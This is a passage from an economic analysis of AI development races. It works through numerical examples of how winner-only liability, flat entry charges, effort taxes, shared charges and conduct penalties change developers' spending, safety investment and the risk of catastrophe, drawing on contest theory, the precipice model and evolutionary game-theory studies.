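In ordinary racing, removing the reward for speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points. If companies already count all the danger they add, removing the reward and moving to the common rule's speed lowers it by only 27 points, from 33% to 6%. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every private reason for speed, including the prize, three times as much relative weight. Liability that makes companies count all the danger they add therefore also makes the prize less dangerous.

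### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't forecasts. Gan assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into research, then chose the value of κ that produced this result. The size of the prize is also assumed.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is only 1.7% a month, and halving the prize lowers it to about 1.4%. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for others' losses would be enough to push companies past the 50% research share, so shrinking the prize couldn't bring them below it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of the chance of catastrophe of 5% to 10%, but the chance should be higher in a full-speed race than in the future in general.

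The companies in the model also choose one research share for the whole period and keep their safety effort fixed. Unlike the firms that Fudenberg and Koh describe, they can't slow down after seeing a rival do so.

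## Penalties that fall on every entrant

Under winner-only liability, a developer that loses pays nothing, however recklessly it raced, and nobody can collect until a winner has caused harm. An all-entrant penalty can reach losers too, and some versions apply before any harm occurs. There are at least four designs:

- A flat entry charge is the same sum for every developer, such as a licence fee for training large models.
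- An effort tax takes a percentage of what each developer spends on the race, for instance through a levy on chips.
- A shared charge falls on every developer when the winner's system causes harm.
- A conduct penalty falls on each developer for its own unsafe conduct, such as skipping tests, whether it wins or loses.

If developers are equally careful, none of these charges changes the difference in payoff between winning and losing, so they must affect the race in other ways. The results below for the Tullock contest and the precipice model are new calculations from the published payoffs.

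### Effort when everyone stays in the race

Aspen, Birch, Cedar and Elm again compete for $100 billion in the simple raffle. Without a charge, each spends $18.75 billion and expects a profit of $6.25 billion. A flat charge F changes a developer's expected profit from pV − x to pV − x − F. Because F is the same whatever the developer spends, the most profitable amount to spend doesn't change. A $5 billion charge cuts each developer's expected profit to $1.25 billion without slowing the race.

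A shared charge works the same way if all the systems are equally dangerous. Aspen then expects the same bill whether it wins or Birch does, so the bill doesn't affect how much effort it makes, just as the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If Aspen thinks its rivals are more careless than it is, a shared charge gives it an extra reason to win, because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

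An effort tax at rate t makes average profit pV − (1 + t)x. Dividing by 1 + t gives pV/(1 + t) − x, the profit from competing for a smaller prize. The tax therefore reduces effort by as much as a proportional charge of t/(1 + t) on the prize. A 25% effort tax has the same effect on effort as a 20% charge on the prize. Each developer spends $15 billion, as it does when the winner expects to owe $20 billion in damages.

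The tax costs each developer $3.75 billion, which is what the developer saves by racing less, so its profit stays at $6.25 billion. Identical developers would therefore have no reason to oppose the tax or to leave the race because of it. Winner-only liability slows the race by the same amount but reduces each developer's profit to $5 billion.

An effort tax doesn't encourage care, even if it exempts safety spending. In the earlier example, each developer had a fixed budget of $10 billion and the winner was liable for harm. A 25% tax on speed leaves the split at about $9 billion for speed and $1 billion for safety. Every developer's $9 billion now buys less speed, so moving a dollar to safety lowers a developer's chance of winning by as much as before. If the tax also covers computing power used for safety, the finding by Jensen and colleagues on higher computing prices applies, and systems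 could become less safe.

### When developers leave

Flat and shared charges can slow the race by driving developers out. In the raffle, each of n identical developers expects a profit of V/n² before any charge. That is $6.25 billion with four developers, $11.1 billion with three and $25 billion with two. Suppose developers first decide whether to enter, then see how many others entered, and then choose their effort. Those that stay out pay nothing.

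If harm has a 40% chance of occurring that nobody can reduce, and every entrant owes $50 billion when it occurs, each entrant expects to pay $20 billion. With four entrants, each would lose $13.75 billion on average, and with three, each would lose $8.9 billion. With two, each would make $5 billion on average, so two stay in the race.

| Charge | Developers that stay | Effort per developer | Total effort | Average profit per developer | Average amount collected |
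|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $18.75 billion | $75 billion | $6.25 billion | $0 |
| Winner owes $50 billion after harm | 4 | $15 billion | $60 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Every entrant owes $50 billion after harm | 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| Entrants split $50 billion after harm | 4 | $18.75 billion | $75 billion | $1.25 billion | $20 billion |
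| 25% tax on effort | 4 | $15 billion | $60 billion | $6.25 billion | $15 billion |

When every entrant owes the full $50 billion, total effort falls by a third, more than under winner-only liability. But each remaining developer spends a third more than it did without the charge. The charge therefore slows AI development if progress depends on the whole industry's spending, but speeds it up if progress depends on how much the best-funded developer spends.

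*Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) gives another reason to expect stronger front-runners. In its model, contestants' performance changes partly at random, and each contestant decides when to stop and pays a fee to submit its entry. A small fee raises the expected performance of the best contestant.

Splitting the $50 billion among the entrants collects as much on average as charging the winner alone, but all four developers stay in the race and compete as hard as they would without a charge. They end up poorer than under winner-only liability because they don't cut their spending on effort.

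That result depends on the order of the developers' decisions. If they chose entry and effort at the same time, a race with only three developers would also be an equilibrium. A fourth developer would face three rivals that each spent $22.2 billion, and it could make at most $3.4 billion before paying its $5 billion share.

Developers can leave abruptly when spending matters more relative to luck. According to *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), contestants whose power on effort is above 1 drop out suddenly rather than gradually cutting their effort, and it can be unclear which ones will remain. With a power of 1.2, each of the four developers expects a profit of $2.5 billion without a charge, so even the $5 billion share would drive one out.

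The problem is even harder when developers have different costs or prizes. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) studies contestants who differ in this way and continue only if they expect at least to break even. When they all face the same gap between winning and losing, a larger gap increases total effort. Jensen and colleagues don't allow entry or exit, and they warn that their model is likely to be a poor fit for cases in which a developer would rather produce nothing.

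### Paying for safety

Suppose developers can make their systems safer while building them, as in the earlier example, where every $0.69 billion of safety spending halves the risk. A flat charge gives them no reason to spend on safety. Under a shared charge, a developer's own safety spending affects what it owes only if it wins. Each developer spends as much on safety as under winner-only liability if every entrant owes the full $50 billion, but much less if they split it, because each would then pay only a quarter of the damages.

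A conduct penalty applies whether or not a developer wins the race. Suppose an inspector estimates the risk that each developer's system would cause harm and charges the developer $50 billion times that risk. Each developer then spends on safety until another dollar would reduce its penalty by only a dollar.

| Charge | Safety spending per developer | Risk of harm | Effort per developer | Average profit per developer |
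|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner owes $50 billion after harm | $1.6 billion | 8% | $18 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Every entrant owes $50 billion after harm | $1.6 billion | 8% | $18.75 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Entrants split $50 billion after harm | $0.2 billion | 32% | $18.75 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Each pays $50 billion times its own risk | $3 billion | 2% | $18.75 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Each pays $12.5 billion times its own risk | $1.6 billion | 8% | $18.75 billion | $3.6 billion |

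All four developers stay in the race in each case, because safety is cheap enough to keep their costs low. If safety were ten times as expensive, each developer would face costs of about $16.9 billion under the full-sized conduct penalty, including its safety spending, and two would leave.

The smaller conduct penalty in the last row collects the same average total as winner-only liability, $4 billion, and produces the same safety. It works better when developers have unequal chances of winning. Under winner-only liability, a developer with a 5% chance of winning would spend nothing on safety and leave its risk at 40%, whereas either conduct penalty would make it as careful as the other developers.

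That extra care is worth paying for only if a losing system can do harm. If the losers shelve their systems, the full-sized penalty makes all four developers pay for precautions that only one of them uses. Safety spending and expected harm then total $13 billion, compared with $10.4 billion under winner-only liability.

If every developer's system can cause $50 billion of harm, whether or not it wins, the comparison reverses. The total is $16 billion under the full-sized penalty and $22.4 billion if each developer spends only $1.6 billion on safety. In Jensen and colleagues' main model, too, any developer can cause a disaster. The assumption that every developer can cause harm also fits accidents during internal testing better than the assumption that only the winner can.

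A shared charge works best when developers can use one another's safety research. Under winner-only liability, they would together spend only $1.6 billion on it. If every entrant must pay $50 billion when harm occurs, each benefits from safer systems whoever wins, so they spend the $3 billion that minimises the sum of safety spending and expected harm. Each developer would also have a reason to help or report a careless rival.

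### Charging every team in the precipice model

If every team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues owes L after a disaster, safety becomes µ(1 + L)/(en) when no team's capability is known, and the leader's safety becomes Δ(1 + L)/e when everyone knows every team's capability. In both cases, the charge multiplies the original safety level by 1 + L, up to complete safety.

Unlike winner-only liability, this charge sets no minimum safety level, because losing doesn't protect a team from having to pay.

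With five teams, e = µ = 1 and no information, safety is 0.2 without a charge. It rises to 0.4 if every team owes 1 after a disaster, and to 0.7 if only the winner does. If the teams split a charge of 1, each owes 0.2 and safety is 0.24.

The table gives the risk of disaster, averaged over the possible capabilities.

| What each team knows | No charge | Every team owes 1 | Winner owes 1 | Every team owes 4 | Winner owes 4 |
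|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 80% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 83% | 72% | 33% | 54% | 3% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 34% | 39% | 8% |

With no information, charging only the winner and charging every team both achieve complete safety once each payer owes 4. A completely safe winner expects to owe nothing, so at that point it makes no difference whether the losers would also have to pay. But after a disaster, the all-team charge would total 20, compared with 4 for the winner-only charge. In the other two information conditions, the all-team charge remains far less effective than the winner-only charge.

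These results assume that no team can leave, and allowing exit changes the ranking. When every team owes 1, each of the five expects a payoff of −0.52 in the no-information race. A team that could quit and avoid the charge would get 0. With three teams left, each would still expect to lose 0.11, so only two would stay, and those two would be completely safe. Under winner-only liability of 1, all five would expect to gain, so they would stay, and safety would be 0.7.

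A penalty for unsafe conduct that every team pays can be smaller than one that only the winner pays and still make complete safety an equilibrium. Suppose each team pays K times its lack of safety, 1 − s, whether it wins or loses. With five teams and no information, complete safety is an equilibrium when K is at least 0.8, because a team that cut its safety would pay even if it lost. If K is lower, such as 0.2, a team might do better to be completely safe and almost certainly lose than to race alongside the others and pay the penalty, so there may be no equilibrium in which all teams choose the same safety level.

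### How a levy can speed up a race

A flat charge can also change how much developers have to lose. In Gan's model, each of the three companies keeps a certain amount whether it wins or loses. Suppose a levy takes half of that amount, but only if there is no catastrophe.

The levy leaves the prize untouched, but the prize grows from half of everything at stake to two-thirds. By Gan's formula, the racing hurdle for accepting a month's delay rises from 8.3% to about 10.8%. Gan's companies already put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, at a hurdle of 10.6%. The levy would therefore raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. Taking the same total from the winner would halve the prize and lower the hurdle to 5.8%. (Gan doesn't consider the levy; these are new calculations.)

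If the levy drove out one of the three companies, the hurdle would fall to about 6.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would be between 53% and 66%. The levy therefore improves safety in this model only if it reduces the number of racers. A regulator might not want that, because fewer companies would control the technology.

### Sanctions in evolutionary models

The researcher The Anh Han and several co-authors have modelled sanctions in AI races with evolutionary game theory. Developers in these models tend to copy strategies that have earned more, and occasionally try another at random, rather than calculating an equilibrium.

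In the baseline race from *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a number of steps to reach supremacy in some field. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and moves one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves s steps (s > 1), but risks a personal setback that would wipe out its earnings. The risk grows with the share of rounds in which the developer ignored safety.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues divide short races into three zones by the risk of a setback, p. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn more per round on average if p is below 1 − 1/s. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback. Because of this advantage, developers tend to copy the safe strategy only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

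If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are at risks of about 33% and 78%. Developers do what is best for them as a group below 33%, where they take risks, and above 78%, where they are safe. Between the two, unsafe behaviour spreads even though they would do better if everyone were safe.

The sanction in this model is a conduct penalty that reduces speed instead of taking money. A safe developer that sees a rival act unsafely can slow it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but this also slows the safe developer. In one example with a 75% risk, each sanction slowed both sides by one unit, which is a safe developer's full normal speed. In the long run, unsafe developers made up 34% of the population, compared with 90% when safe developers instead rewarded one another on the same terms.

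Strong sanctions could therefore help even when they were expensive to impose. When the risk was low, however, sanctions that cost the punisher little and slowed the offender a lot suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited developers as a group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards didn't cause it, so the researchers suggest rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions are the stronger choice when the risk is known to be high.

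The model's measure of social welfare includes only the developers' payoffs. If each setback also cost the public as much as it cost the developer, risk-taking would stop being socially worthwhile at a risk of about 17% instead of 33%. (This is a new calculation from the model's payoffs.) Some of the innovation that sanctions suppress in the model would therefore be harmful if the public's losses were included.

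#### Sanctions for broken promises

A regulator may not know which zone a race is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) try to avoid this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* by letting pairs of developers agree to be safe. Only a developer that breaks such an agreement faces a sanction, either from the other developer or from an institution such as the European Union.

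At low risk, developers that refuse to make promises and openly take risks become dominant, so the sanctions don't suppress useful innovation. At intermediate risk, developers that keep their promises and punish cheats become dominant. These developers also act unsafely when they have no agreement, so others gain no speed advantage over them by refusing to make one.

This result depends on sanctions that hurt cheaters enough to deter them. When sanctions are inefficient, some developers promise to be safe and then cheat. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a weaker design because it sets no penalties, as Gan notes.

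#### Long races and unequal connections

In a long race, everyday earnings matter more than the distant prize. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) describe long races in which developers are too cautious and regulation would need to encourage risk-taking.

One reason is that customers abandon developers they catch acting unsafely, which already works as a conduct penalty. With the paper's payoffs, a speed of 1.5 and a 50% chance of detection in each round, two unsafe developers would each earn more than two safe ones at any setback risk below a third. Imitation would still favour the safe strategy, even with no risk of a setback, because a safe developer takes the market when its rival gets caught. An extra fine would make this over-caution worse. (The 50% example is a new calculation.)

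Cimpeanu and colleagues also vary which developers compete with each other. Arranging developers on a grid, so that each has the same number of rivals, barely changes the results. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common and sanctions are less necessary. Real technology industries are closer to this second case, so the earlier models may overstate how much regulation a race needs.

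### How large a conduct penalty must be

A penalty that removes only the immediate saving from unsafe work may be far too small. Fernández Domingos and Han gave participants 1 point in a round when both players were safe, and gave a player who was unsafe while the other was safe 2.4 points. The winner of the race also received 100 points, or 50 after a tie.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and one player always chooses safety. A second player who does the same gets 59 points. By choosing the unsafe option just once, the second player would win outright and get 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing everything when the maximum setback risk is 90%. The expected payoff is about 99 points. A penalty would have to exceed 40 points to deter that one choice, although its immediate benefit is only 1.4 points. (This is a new calculation from the rules of the experiment.)

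Participants in the experiment tended to take more risks while they were behind, but the setback didn't apply to players who finished behind. This is a reason to prefer a penalty that also applies to losers. Fernández Domingos and Han didn't test such a penalty, though they list liability among the measures that future experiments should examine.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models as players and extended it to five competitors. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and the models' choices sometimes changed when the researchers described the game differently. Some models could recall the rules but calculated the expected payoffs badly. The models' behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how companies would respond to penalties.

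### Who checks the conduct

A regulator needs only a list of developers to levy a flat charge and their accounts to levy an effort tax, but to impose a conduct penalty it must judge how dangerous a system is before the system has harmed anyone. Tsoy finds that audits with fines increase safety investment without costing the government extra money, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but someone has to fund them. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption when developers can't reliably measure how dangerous their own systems are.

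Users can do some of the checking. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated dealings between users and AI developers. Safe systems become widely used if the penalty for an unsafe one exceeds the extra cost of making it safe and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. If users adopt every system without checking, an unsafe developer saves the cost of safety and loses only the penalty, so the penalty has to be larger than that cost.

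Users who check whether a system is safe can also punish an unsafe developer by leaving. But checking takes time or money, and it seems pointless once most systems are safe. The penalty then has to deter unsafe work even when users stop checking. Developers in this model don't race one another, so the required penalty could be much larger in a race, where unsafe work also improves the chance of winning.

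Insurers could also check companies' precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring every frontier AI company to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would require minimum precautions from all of them and, unlike the companies, wouldn't have to trade safety research against faster development. A premium that depended on a company's precautions would work like a conduct penalty, while a uniform premium would work like a flat entry charge. Premiums would depend heavily on the liability rules, because insurers base their prices on what they expect their customers to owe.

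## When the racers are unequal

Suppose only two developers, Birch and Elm, are left in the race, and Birch is ahead. Winning is worth $150 billion to Birch, which already has customers to sell to, but only $75 billion to Elm. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a gap like this can also stand for a difference in ability. A developer that needs twice as much money to make the same progress behaves as if its prize were half as large.

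If Birch alone is liable for harm, Elm becomes more likely to win. That can make the race more dangerous if Elm's system is riskier.

### A charge on the leader alone

As in the race between identical developers, each developer spends until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. If x₁ and V₁ are Birch's effort and prize, and x₂ and V₂ are Elm's, then in the simple raffle this means V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂, so a developer whose prize is twice its rival's spends twice as much as the rival and wins twice as often. The efforts are x₁ = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and x₂ = V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)².

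Mealem and Nitzan (2012), in *Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction*, give these formulas for any power on effort. The results for Birch and Elm are new calculations, which assume that Birch's system has a 10% chance of causing harm and Elm's a 40% chance. The overall risk is the average of the two, weighted by each developer's chance of winning.

| Expected charge on winning | Birch's effort | Elm's effort | Birch's chance of winning | Overall risk |
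|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $33.3 billion | $16.7 billion | 67% | 20% |
| $50 billion for Birch | $24.5 billion | $18.4 billion | 57% | 23% |
| $50 billion for Elm | $18.4 billion | $3.1 billion | 86% | 14% |
| $50 billion for either | $16.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 80% | 16% |
| A third of either's prize | $22.2 billion | $11.1 billion | 67% | 20% |

Charging Birch alone lowers total effort from $50 billion to $42.9 billion, but the overall risk rises because Elm, whose system is more dangerous, wins more often. Elm also spends more. Without the charge, Elm holds back because extra spending seldom changes who wins against a much stronger rival. As the charge shrinks Birch's net prize, the contest becomes closer and extra spending does more to raise Elm's chance of winning. Elm's effort peaks at $18.75 billion, when the charge reaches $75 billion and the two net prizes are equal. Raising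 the charge further makes both developers spend less.

Elm's expected profit rises from $8.3 billion to $13.8 billion when Birch has to pay the charge, so Elm would have good reason to lobby for such a law. Birch slows down more when Elm has to pay than when Birch itself does, because it has less to fear from a weaker challenger.

The odds shift towards Elm only if the charge takes a larger proportion of Birch's prize than of Elm's. A liability rule that covered both developers would usually shift them towards Birch. If the winner owed $100 billion after causing harm, Birch would expect to pay $10 billion and Elm $40 billion. Birch's chance of winning would rise to 80%, and the overall risk would fall to 16%. The difficult case is when Elm escapes liability or is far less exposed to it.

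### How much safer the leader must become

Liability also gives Birch a reason to make its own system safer. An expected bill of $50 billion at a 10% risk means damages of $500 billion, which Birch is assumed to be able to pay.

If Birch's net prize stayed at $100 billion, Birch would have to halve its risk, from 10% to 5%, to bring the overall risk back to 20%. But with a safer system, Birch would also owe less in expected damages, which would restore some of its prize and some of its chance of winning. If the precautions cost nothing, cutting its risk to 7% would be enough. Birch would therefore have to cut its risk to between 5% and 7%, depending on what the precautions cost.

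Suppose Birch can buy safety after winning, and each halving of its risk costs the same amount. At the low rate used earlier, $0.69 billion per halving, Birch would cut its risk to 0.2%, and the overall risk would fall to 14%, nearly all of it from Elm. Liability for Birch alone lowers the overall risk as long as a halving costs less than about $20 billion. Above that price, Birch doesn't buy enough safety to make up for Elm's higher chance of winning.

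If the leader has the more dangerous system, the shift in odds makes the race safer. With a 40% risk for Birch and 10% for Elm, charging Birch $50 billion lowers the overall risk from 30% to 27%, even if neither developer becomes more careful.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han doesn't settle which case is more likely. Players tended to take more risks when they were behind, which fits a careless Elm. But the winners had, on average, chosen the unsafe option more often than the losers, so a developer may be ahead because it took more risks.

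If Birch thinks Elm's system is more dangerous, the saviour premium in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives Birch an extra reason to win, which would offset part of the charge.

### When the highest effort always wins

The raffle gives a developer some chance of winning even if its rival spends much more. In an all-pay auction, the developer that spends the most wins for certain, and the others still lose what they spent.

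In *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, Hillman and Samet (1987) explain why no fixed level of spending is stable under this rule. If two contenders tie for the highest bid, either can win by adding a dollar. A lower bidder is wasting its money and should bid nothing, but then the highest bidder could save money by bidding less. In equilibrium, contenders therefore choose their bids at random from a range, so that rivals can't predict them.

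Hillman and Samet show that when the prize is worth the same to every contender, total spending equals the prize on average, however many contenders there are. Four identical developers competing for $100 billion would together spend an average of $100 billion. An expected liability of $20 billion would lower this to $80 billion, the same 20% reduction as in the raffle. Their average profits would be zero with or without the liability.

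Unequal prizes change the effect of liability. In the equilibrium that Baye and colleagues describe, Birch is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and Elm's prize, so it spends half of Elm's prize on average. Elm stays out with probability (V₁ − V₂)/V₁, and otherwise spends an amount in the same range.

| Expected charge on winning | Birch's average effort | Elm's average effort | Total | Birch's chance of winning | Overall risk |
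|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $37.5 billion | $18.8 billion | $56.3 billion | 75% | 17.5% |
| $50 billion for Birch | $37.5 billion | $28.1 billion | $65.6 billion | 62.5% | 21.3% |
| $50 billion for Elm | $12.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $14.6 billion | 92% | 12.5% |
| $50 billion for either | $12.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $15.6 billion | 87.5% | 13.8% |

The deduction that reduced total effort in the raffle increases it here. Birch's average effort doesn't change, because its bids have to leave Elm indifferent between the amounts it might spend, and that depends only on Elm's prize. Elm's bids depend on Birch's prize in the same way, so when the deduction shrinks Birch's prize, Elm stays out a quarter of the time instead of half.

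Total effort rises until the charge on Birch reaches $75 billion, where effort peaks, also at $75 billion. Effort falls below its original level only when the charge exceeds about $88 billion, and by then Elm wins 59% of the time. To offset the shift, Birch would also have to become safer than it would in the raffle. If its net prize stayed at $100 billion, it would need to reduce its risk from 10% to 4%.

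A third developer, Cedar, with a smaller prize than Elm's would not take part. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, use this discouragement to explain why so few groups lobby for a given political favour. A large enough charge on the leader could bring Cedar in. If Cedar's prize were $60 billion and Birch faced a charge of $100 billion, Birch would drop out and leave the race to Elm and Cedar.

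#### Which rule fits an AI race

Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, report a result by the economist Hanming Fang that the auction produces more total effort than the raffle only if the larger prize is less than about 2.4 times the smaller one. They explain that the gap between the prizes largely determines how intense the auction is but affects effort in the raffle less. A charge that narrows the gap can therefore intensify an auction more than a raffle.

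Many real races probably lie between these extremes. If the power on effort in the Tullock contest is 1.3 instead of 1, a $50 billion charge on Birch still reduces total effort, but by 9% instead of 14%. Mealem and Nitzan also report that a Tullock contest with a power of 2 or more has an equilibrium equivalent to the auction's, so the charge can speed up the race even when the higher spender isn't certain to win. At a power of 2, a developer that spends twice as much as its rival still loses 20% of the time.

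Emery-Xu and colleagues expect spending to outweigh luck, and a small lead to be decisive, when it is clear how to turn research capability into success, for instance when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Luck matters more when researchers still have to search through many ideas for one that works. A race to train a larger version of a familiar model would be closer to the auction. A race would be closer to the raffle if it depended on an undiscovered method, or if customers divided their business among several developers.

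Developers may also care more about winning than about profit. Some models of AI races assume that each team maximises its chance of winning, provided it doesn't expect to lose money. With the raffle's odds, a developer breaks even when total effort equals its own prize. Birch would therefore spend $150 billion, and Elm would stay out because it would expect to lose money by joining. A $50 billion charge would cut Birch's effort to $100 billion and still keep Elm out, so the risk would stay at 10%. If the charge passed $75 billion, Birch would leave, Elm would race alone, and the risk would rise to 40%. A regulator would need to know Elm's prize to identify that threshold.

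### Taxing the racers differently

Liability that falls on one developer is a form of differential prize taxation, in which contestants pay different amounts if they win. Mealem and Nitzan study an organiser who wants contestants to exert as much effort as possible, such as an official collecting bribes. The organiser can tax one contestant's prize and subsidise the other's, but expected taxes must equal expected subsidies.

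In the all-pay auction, the organiser does best by making the two prizes equal. Birch and Elm would each compete for $112.5 billion, and total effort would double from $56.3 billion to $112.5 billion. In the raffle, the organiser should narrow the gap but not close it. For Birch and Elm, the best prizes would be about $124 billion and $105 billion, which would raise total effort from $50 billion to $57 billion. (The dollar figures are new calculations from Mealem and Nitzan's conditions.)

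Leader-only liability resembles half of this scheme, because it taxes the stronger contestant without subsidising the weaker one. It encourages effort by narrowing the gap between the contestants, but discourages effort by lowering the combined value of the prizes. The lower value matters more in the raffle, and the narrower gap matters more in the auction.

A regulator that wanted less effort would do better to widen the gap by charging Elm. This works well, as the tables show, but it also protects the leader from competition. If Birch had the 40% risk and Elm the 10%, a $50 billion charge on Elm would also raise the overall risk in the raffle from 30% to 36%.

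If the charge rises with danger, nobody has to pick the right developer in advance. Suppose the winner pays a tax on its prize at a rate equal to its system's risk. If Elm is the riskier developer, the net prizes are $135 billion for Birch and $45 billion for Elm. In the raffle, total effort falls to $33.8 billion and the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. If Birch is the riskier developer, the same tax lowers the overall risk from 30% to 27%. The expected bill under liability also rises with the probability of harm, so liability has the same advantage, but only if courts can reach both developers.

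### A rival beyond the court's reach

If Elm is based in a country whose courts won't enforce the damages, Birch would face the full $50 billion charge and Elm might face none, as in the difficult case above. The odds would stay at two to one only if Elm also lost a third of its prize, or $25 billion.

Part of that could come from Elm's customers. Under the bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer the court can't reach, so American businesses would pay less for Elm's system. If this took $15 billion off Elm's prize, Birch's chance of winning in the raffle would be 62.5%, and the overall risk would be about 21% instead of 23%. The effect would be small if Elm sold mostly at home, or if its government wanted the system for military use and didn't care about foreign sales.

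*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that a lagging state won't always use a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader. A liability rule that slowed only the leader could make catching up more likely, and so lead the laggard to take the risk sooner.

When one company slows down, its rivals may slow down too rather than speed up. In Gan's model, a slowdown by one company improves its rivals' chances of winning, which also gives them more to lose in a shared catastrophe. With two equal companies, a small slowdown by one leads the other to slow down. With four, the others slow down only if the prize is more than eight times what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. Otherwise they speed up. Liability that bound one of several companies could thus make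 the rest either slow down or speed up.

#### What the rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that learning about a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. A leader that faces liability may not get the benefit of a large lead, because liability makes winning less attractive to it.

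In the earlier public-information example from the precipice model, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, Birch wins with a safety level of 0.4 if nobody is liable. If only Birch owes damages, small damages don't change this result, because Elm's willingness to cut safety still determines how careful Birch can be and still win. When damages exceed half the value of a success, Birch would rather lose than win at that safety level, so Elm wins instead.

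At damages equal to the value of a success, Elm wins with a safety level of at most 0.4, so the risk of disaster is still at least 60%. If Elm had owed the same damages, Birch could have won with a safety level of 0.93. Much higher damages would help somewhat even if only Birch owed them. At four times the value of a success, Birch would be so reluctant to win that Elm could raise its own safety to 0.67 and stay ahead. (These are new calculations from the published payoffs, using the safest equilibrium in each case.)

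If the developers didn't know each other's capability, Birch couldn't be sure that it was ahead or that Elm would win if Birch held back. The example therefore applies best to rivals that can measure each other's systems, for instance because both have released earlier versions.

### When the most reckless player sets the risk

In the precipice model, only the winner's safety affects the outcome. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that any player can cause the catastrophe. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a Tullock contest, but if any player goes past an unknown threshold, all of them suffer the catastrophe.

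The player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk, so any other player can loosen its own to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding danger. All players therefore choose the same level in every equilibrium where none of them randomises. The player that values winning most, relative to avoiding a catastrophe, determines how safe that level can be, because it has the most to gain from loosening its restrictions further.

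Suppose a catastrophe would cost Birch and Elm $1,000 billion each. Winning is worth 0.15 of that loss to Birch and 0.075 to Elm. In Polborn's numerical example, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range. With two players, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then 1/(1 + 4(1 + π/2)/(απ)). Here π is the higher of the two values, and α is the power on technological strength. With α = 3, the probability is 9.5%. (The figures for Birch and Elm are new calculations, in which liability lowers the value of winning.)

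A $50 billion charge on Birch lowers π to 0.1 and the probability to 6.7%. In the raffle, the same charge made the race riskier. Here, Elm can't exploit Birch's caution by being more reckless, because Elm would bear the catastrophe too and values winning less than Birch does. Once the charge on Birch exceeds $75 billion, Elm values winning more than Birch does, and the probability stays at 5.1% unless Elm also has to pay.

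If Birch is the developer the court cannot reach, charging Elm leaves the probability at 9.5%, however large the damages. Similarly, with more developers, the safest equilibrium would be no safer if a country imposed liability on all of them except the one that most wanted to win.

In Polborn's model, players pay nothing to loosen their restrictions. If building a stronger system also cost money, players that valued winning much less than the others might stop short of the most reckless level. Charging them could then make their systems safer, but it wouldn't lower the probability of catastrophe as long as the player that valued winning most was as reckless as before.

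Even a charge on the right player might not work, because complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium in this model. No player can reduce the danger by being careful alone. Polborn follows an earlier argument that players would settle on the safest equilibrium, and notes that they would reach it if they moved one after another. Rivals that moved at the same time and expected each other to be reckless might not reach it.

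## When the winner cannot pay

A developer with a 40% chance of owing $50 billion has an expected liability of $20 billion only if it can pay the full $50 billion. If its assets are worth less, it will lose less than the harm it causes. Economists call a defendant that can't pay in full judgment-proof. The problem matters more as governments rely more on liability. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

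Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident and owes $100,000. They can lose only $30,000, so damages above that amount don't affect their behaviour. Shavell shows that people in this position take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose.

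### Capping the deduction

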